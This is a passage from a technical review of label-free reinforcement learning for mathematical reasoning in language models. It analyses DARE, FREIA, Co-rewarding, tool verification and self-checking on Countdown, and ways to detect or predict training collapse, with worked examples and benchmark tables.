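Here $n(a)$ is the number of rollouts that give answer $a$, $u(a)$ is their mean token entropy and $M$ is the total number of rollouts. The second term of the reward is a bonus for rare but confident answers, with a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The trainer also drops answers whose score falls below a threshold and recomputes the rest.

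Suppose five of ten rollouts end in 631, three in 621 and two in 721. Let the entropy be 0.2 for those ending in 621 and 0.3 for the others. The scores are then 0.43 for 631, 0.39 for 621 and 0.17 for 721. With the bonus, 621 earns the largest reward if $\alpha$ is above 0.21. But if the five rollouts had ended in the correct answer, 621, and the three more confident ones in 631, the same formula would have given the wrong answer the largest reward.

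DARE and SCRL therefore both depend on correct solutions having lower entropy than wrong ones, which is true on average. For Qwen2.5-3B before training, Yan and colleagues measured a mean entropy of 0.208 for correct rollouts and 0.288 for wrong ones on AIME 2024, and 0.245 and 0.272 on MATH-500. However, these averages mix problems of different difficulty, and correct rollouts come mostly from easier problems, on which the model is probably more confident whether or not its answer is right. Both methods depend on the gap between right and wrong answers to the same problem, which may be smaller.

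DARE's gains over TTRL were modest and smaller on larger models. Averaged over five benchmarks, they were 2.6 points for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 2.0 for Qwen3-1.7B, 0.6 for Qwen3-4B and 0.9 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

Du and colleagues conclude from their ablation that the distribution-based reward contributes most of the improvement, but this is true only of the improvement over the untrained model. The table adds their TTRL scores, which are the relevant baseline.

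| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | AIME 2024 | AMC |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.7% | 28.6% |
| TTRL | 15.8% | 47.3% |
| Distribution-based reward alone | 16.6% | 48.0% |
| DARE, with bonus and pruning | 19.8% | 50.2% |

Keeping the whole distribution scores less than a point higher than the majority vote, and the bonus and pruning together add another two or three points. The small advantage on AMC is also uncertain, because Zuo and colleagues reported a TTRL score of 48.9% for the same model.

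### FREIA: changing the reward as agreement grows

A weak majority could be a reason to explore and a strong one a reason to consolidate. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Free Energy-Driven Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Advantage Shaping for Unsupervised Reasoning*, build this idea into a method called FREIA. Let $f_j$ be the share of rollouts that give answer $j$, and let $K$ be the number of different answers. FREIA squares the shares and rescales them, which gives $w_j = f_j^2/\sum_k f_k^2$, and computes a group confidence

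$$C = 1 - \frac{H(w)}{\log K},$$

where $H(w)$ is the entropy of these weights. $C$ is near 1 when one answer dominates and 0 when all are equally common. A rollout with answer $a_i$ gets the reward

$$r_i = C\,\mathbf{1}[a_i = \hat a] + (1-C)\tanh(-\log w_{a_i}).$$

The first term is the majority vote. The second is larger for rarer answers, and $\tanh$ keeps it below 1.

Huang and colleagues work through a case in which five of eight rollouts share a wrong answer and the other three are correct. The confidence is only 0.17, so the majority receives a reward of 0.41 and the minority 0.72, and training favours the correct answer. But the reward depends only on the counts, so if the five had been correct, FREIA would have favoured the three wrong rollouts by the same amount. With a split of six to two, FREIA favours the majority instead, with a reward of 0.58 against 0.46 for the minority.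 The method therefore relies on narrow majorities between two answers usually being wrong and wider ones usually being right.

The name comes from the free energy principle, a theory of how brains reduce uncertainty, and Huang and colleagues derive the reward from it. However, their derivation assumes that the most common answer can be used in place of the true one, so it gives no independent reason to trust the vote.

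FREIA also adjusts the advantages according to the skewness $S$ of the rewards, which is negative when most rewards are high and a few are low. It multiplies positive advantages by $\sigma(-S)$ and negative ones by $\sigma(S)$. If seven of eight rollouts agree, this reduces the penalty on the eighth from −2.65 to −0.25, which is useful if the eighth is correct.

FREIA's average accuracy across six mathematics benchmarks was 0.4 to 0.6 points higher than TTRL's for the three models tested. These margins depend on very few questions. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, FREIA solved one more problem than TTRL on each of two AIME tests, and those two problems added 1.1 points to its average, more than its whole lead over TTRL.

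| Average of six benchmarks | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTRL | 38.1% | 29.5% | 45.4% |
| FREIA without the exploration term | 36.3% | 28.5% | 43.5% |
| FREIA without the skewness adjustment | 37.3% | 29.3% | 44.8% |
| FREIA | 38.5% | 30.1% | 45.9% |

In the ablation, FREIA without the exploration term is essentially a majority vote with adjusted advantages, and it does worse than TTRL on all three models. The new reward without the adjustment also does worse than TTRL. The reward and the adjustment might work only in combination, but the small final gain is weak evidence for that. Using the confidence to set the balance between consensus and exploration did help on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, where the average was 38.5%, compared with 37.8% for the best of three fixed balances.

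### Co-rewarding: labels from a second view

The methods so far score the answers that one policy gives to one wording of a question. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) takes the labels from elsewhere, in one version from the policy's answers to a second wording. A separate model, Qwen3-32B, rewrites each question with a new setting but the same answer. The policy answers both wordings, and the majority answer to each becomes the label for the other.

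In another version, a slowly updated copy of the policy supplies the labels. The copy answers each question eight times, and the policy earns a reward for matching the copy's majority answer. At each step, the trainer moves the copy's parameters towards the policy's, closing about 1% of the gap between them at the start of training and almost none of it by the end. After 300 updates, the copy's parameters are a weighted average in which its starting parameters still have a weight of roughly a fifth. A third version combines the slow copy with the rewritten questions.

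The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 after training on about 14,000 problems from DAPO, the collection on which plain majority voting tends to collapse.

| Model | Before | Vote | Rewritten question | Slow copy | Both | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 72.4% | 78.6% | 78.4% | 80.6% | 81.6% | 86.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 71.2% | 73.4% | 73.8% | 77.8% | 79.2% | 83.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 39.2% | 42.8% | 46.0% | 49.8% | 48.6% | 49.4% |

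Training remained stable throughout with the slow copy. With rewritten questions alone, it was stable on the 7,500 problems of MATH but collapsed on DAPO. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the rewritten DAPO questions differed less from the originals.

They also isolated the effect of exchanging labels between wordings. On MATH, Qwen3-8B-Base reached 81.2% with exchanged labels and 80.2% when it trained on both wordings but labeled each by its own vote. For Llama, the figures were 50.2% and 48.0%. The rest of the gain over plain voting came from the additional questions.

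Freezing the copy that produces the labels at the starting model, instead of updating it slowly, lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 80.6% to 78.0% for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 49.8% to 45.0% for Llama. The frozen copy's labels could not improve, whereas the slowly updated copy's labels became more accurate during training. Labels from plain voting improved briefly and then became almost entirely wrong.

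The slow copy seems to help mainly by preventing collapse. Zhang and colleagues trained two models on the 83 AMC problems, a set small enough for plain voting to remain stable. Both models did worse with the slow copy than with plain voting. Averaged over 64 attempts per problem, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41.6% with the slow copy and 44.4% with plain voting, and Qwen3-8B-Base scored 49.3% and 51.4%.

### When two views share an error

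Exchanging labels between wordings does not make them more accurate on average. Suppose the correct answer is 621, and the policy usually answers 631 to the original question and 621 to the rewritten one. After the exchange, the original question has the correct label and the rewritten one has the wrong label. The exchange still helps, because it keeps training on each wording from reinforcing that wording's own majority answer. If the policy usually answers 631 to both, training proceeds as it would with a plain vote.

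A trainer could instead keep only the prompts on which the two views agree, but this removes only errors that they don't share. If each view is wrong on a share $q$ of prompts and the correlation between their errors is $c$, both are wrong on a share

$$q^2 + c\,q(1-q).$$

If two views each fail on a fraction $q = 0.3$ of prompts, both fail on 9% of prompts when their errors are independent, 26% when the correlation $c$ between their errors is 0.8, and 30% when they always fail together. The trainer can't measure $c$ without labels.

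How correlated the errors on two wordings of a question are likely to be depends on their cause. If a policy misreads an awkward sentence, new wording may well fix the problem. If it makes a borrowing error whenever it subtracts 189 from 810, rewriting the subtraction as a word problem won't help. Ding proposed that collapse comes from a shift in parameters that all prompts share. Such a shift would affect both wordings, which may be why rewriting the questions failed to prevent collapse on DAPO.

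The slow copy starts out identical to the policy, so it shares all of the policy's biases at first and protects only against errors that the policy acquires later. As with frozen labels, a policy that starts to give the same answer to every problem loses reward, but if the shift continues for long enough, the copy will start to give that answer too.

Rewriting the questions also brings in some outside knowledge. The rewriter, Qwen3-32B, was larger than any of the trained models and had to recognise which changes would leave the answer intact. When Zhang and colleagues used Qwen3-8B as the rewriter instead, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 79.2% on MATH-500, slightly below the 79.8% it reached with plain voting. On GSM8K it scored 92.7%, still above the 89.8% it reached with voting. A 1.7-billion-parameter rewriter produced usable versions of only 27% of the questions.

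### Checking the votes with a tool

A computation can supply evidence that the policy's own probabilities do not contain. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of this kind to TTRL. A verifier, which is itself a language model, reads each rollout and turns the rollout's calculations into a short Python program, which an interpreter runs. If the output matches the rollout's final answer, the rollout gets $\omega$ votes instead of one. The answer with the most votes becomes the pseudo-label.

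Suppose four of eight rollouts end in 631, three in 621 and one in 721. The program computes 810 − 189 = 621, so only the three correct rollouts pass. With $\omega = 2$, 621 gets six votes and wins over 631, which has four. If seven rollouts had ended in 631 and one in 621, $\omega$ would have to exceed 7 for 621 to win. If none had ended in 621, no weight could make it the label, because the method counts only answers that the policy has produced.

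The interpreter checks the arithmetic but not whether the calculation fits the question. If a rollout adds 189 instead of subtracting it, a program that copies the rollout's steps will return 999, and the wrong answer will pass. The verifier is given the question and might catch the mistake, but then the result depends on its judgement.

Across five models of one to four billion parameters, Liao and colleagues report average gains over TTRL of 1.5 to 2.9 points on AIME 2024, AMC and MATH-500. The largest relative gain was on AIME 2024, where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 20.8%, compared with 15.8% for TTRL. On MATH-500, the same model gained 0.2 points on the easiest problems and 2.0 on the hardest. Its average gain across all three benchmarks was 2.9 points, only slightly more than the 2.5 points that DARE added for the same model on the same benchmarks, even though the tool adds real evidence.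 Perhaps many of the remaining errors come from setting up the problem incorrectly, which running the code does not fix.

Tool verification works without an answer key, and Liao and colleagues describe it as label-free. It still uses some external supervision, because an interpreter's output for 810 − 189 doesn't depend on the policy's predictions. This outside check lets the method distinguish some wrong majority answers from right ones, but it is available only where a tool can test the reasoning, as in arithmetic, programming and some logic puzzles.

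### Countdown: the model checks its own sums

He and colleagues tried having the model check its own answers in Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Making 107 from 4, 7 and 25 takes some searching, but checking the solution, 25 × 4 + 7, takes two easy steps. The model proposes expressions and then judges whether they reach the target, and these judgments supply the reward.

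This reward doesn't depend on how often the policy proposes an expression. If the model is more likely to accept a correct expression than a wrong one, Youden's index is positive, and according to Rad et al.'s theory the updates point in the right direction even when most proposals are wrong. He et al. class the reward as external because it relies on solutions being easier to check than to find. But if no program does the arithmetic, the model's judgment is still a self-estimate.

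The results were promising but unstable. Reward accuracy fell for part of the training before it recovered, and the outcome depended on how the prompt was worded. Both could plausibly happen because the same parameters solve and check, so an update that changes the proposals can also change the verdicts. While accuracy was falling, a trainer without labels could not have known that the verdicts would become reliable again. He and colleagues describe the evidence as preliminary, and most questions are harder to check than a Countdown expression.

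### What can a trainer monitor?

The vote share is a poor guide to whether the estimates have failed. It rises towards 100% even when almost every label is wrong, as in Wang and colleagues' AIME 2025 run.

Entropy has the same weakness. In one run by Huang and colleagues, entropy fell steadily and group confidence rose while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B improved. A monitor that treated falling entropy as a warning would have stopped that run.

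How quickly the reward rises may be more informative. Zhang and colleagues found that it peaked quickly in runs that later collapsed, but rose gradually in training with an answer key or the slow copy. A fast rise does not prove that something is wrong, however, because a policy can also settle quickly on a small set of problems without losing accuracy.

A change in response length can reveal a collapse, but the direction of the change depends on the reward. Responses became short with a majority vote, while an entropy reward led the model to repeat itself until it reached the length limit. Training with an answer key also made some models' responses longer, so length alone is ambiguous, although a trainer can easily detect endless repetition.

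Readable text does not rule out collapse either. In one example, a model trained on votes correctly worked out that 109 + 33 = 142 and then gave 0 as its final answer. Such a collapse can leave other abilities almost intact. When Qwen3-4B-Base collapsed after training on votes, its score fell from 73.4% to 2.8% on MATH-500, but only from 53.0% to 52.8% on CRUX, a test of predicting what code does. Counting how often different problems get the same answer would detect this failure, but not the kind that Ding produced by rewarding balanced answers.

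A trainer could also compare the policy's majority answers with those of the original model. A sudden increase in disagreement would show that training is changing many answers at once, but not whether the new answers are better, as some of them are in successful runs.

### Early stopping

Stopping before the collapse preserves most of the early gain, but choosing when to stop usually takes true labels. Zhang and colleagues used 5,000 MATH problems with known answers to monitor training. For Qwen3-4B-Base, they report the vote and confidence rewards' scores from before the collapse. Even so, the vote reached 73.4% on MATH-500, and the slow copy, which could keep learning from the rest of the data, reached 77.8%.

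Yan and colleagues likewise shortened one TTRL run to keep it from collapsing, and they report TTRL's peak score on Minerva, before accuracy fell. These choices are fair to TTRL, but a trainer without labels could not have made them in the same way.

A small labelled set would be enough to detect a severe failure. With 100 problems and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is five percentage points, so a fall to almost zero would be obvious, but a decline of a few points could be due to chance. A fixed limit on the number of steps requires no labels during the run, but the safe limit depends on the model, the problems and the settings, and has to be found in earlier runs.

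### Model Collapse Step

He and colleagues train a model on a self-estimated reward and record the step at which reward accuracy collapses, which they call the Model Collapse Step. A later collapse suggests that the model's confidence is a better guide to correctness, and they propose the step as an indicator of how much a model will benefit from reinforcement learning.

Reward accuracy has been presented as needing no true labels. That can be true of the training, which uses only the model's own rewards, but measuring reward accuracy requires the true answers to the problems in the run, because it is defined as the share of rollouts that get the same reward as the true answer would have given them. A version without labels would have to rely on a symptom instead, such as a jump in the vote reward, and would be as ambiguous as that symptom.

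The Model Collapse Step also can't give advance warning of a run's collapse, because developers can only record it after the run has collapsed. It could help a developer choose between models, or set a limit for later runs under the same conditions. It is a poor guide to runs on different problems, since the size and difficulty of the training set also affect when collapse occurs.

### Predicting collapse before training starts

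Ding's predictor avoids the sacrificial run by using measurements of the initial network. It ranked runs well, with an area under the curve of 0.87. This means that 87% of the time, it gives a randomly chosen run that collapsed a higher risk than a randomly chosen run that didn't.

Even a good ranking does not provide a safe cut-off. The network with a predicted growth of zero, the lowest possible risk, still collapsed in 40% of its runs. All of these tests used small networks on a task with two possible answers, so it is unknown how well the ranking would carry over to a language model.
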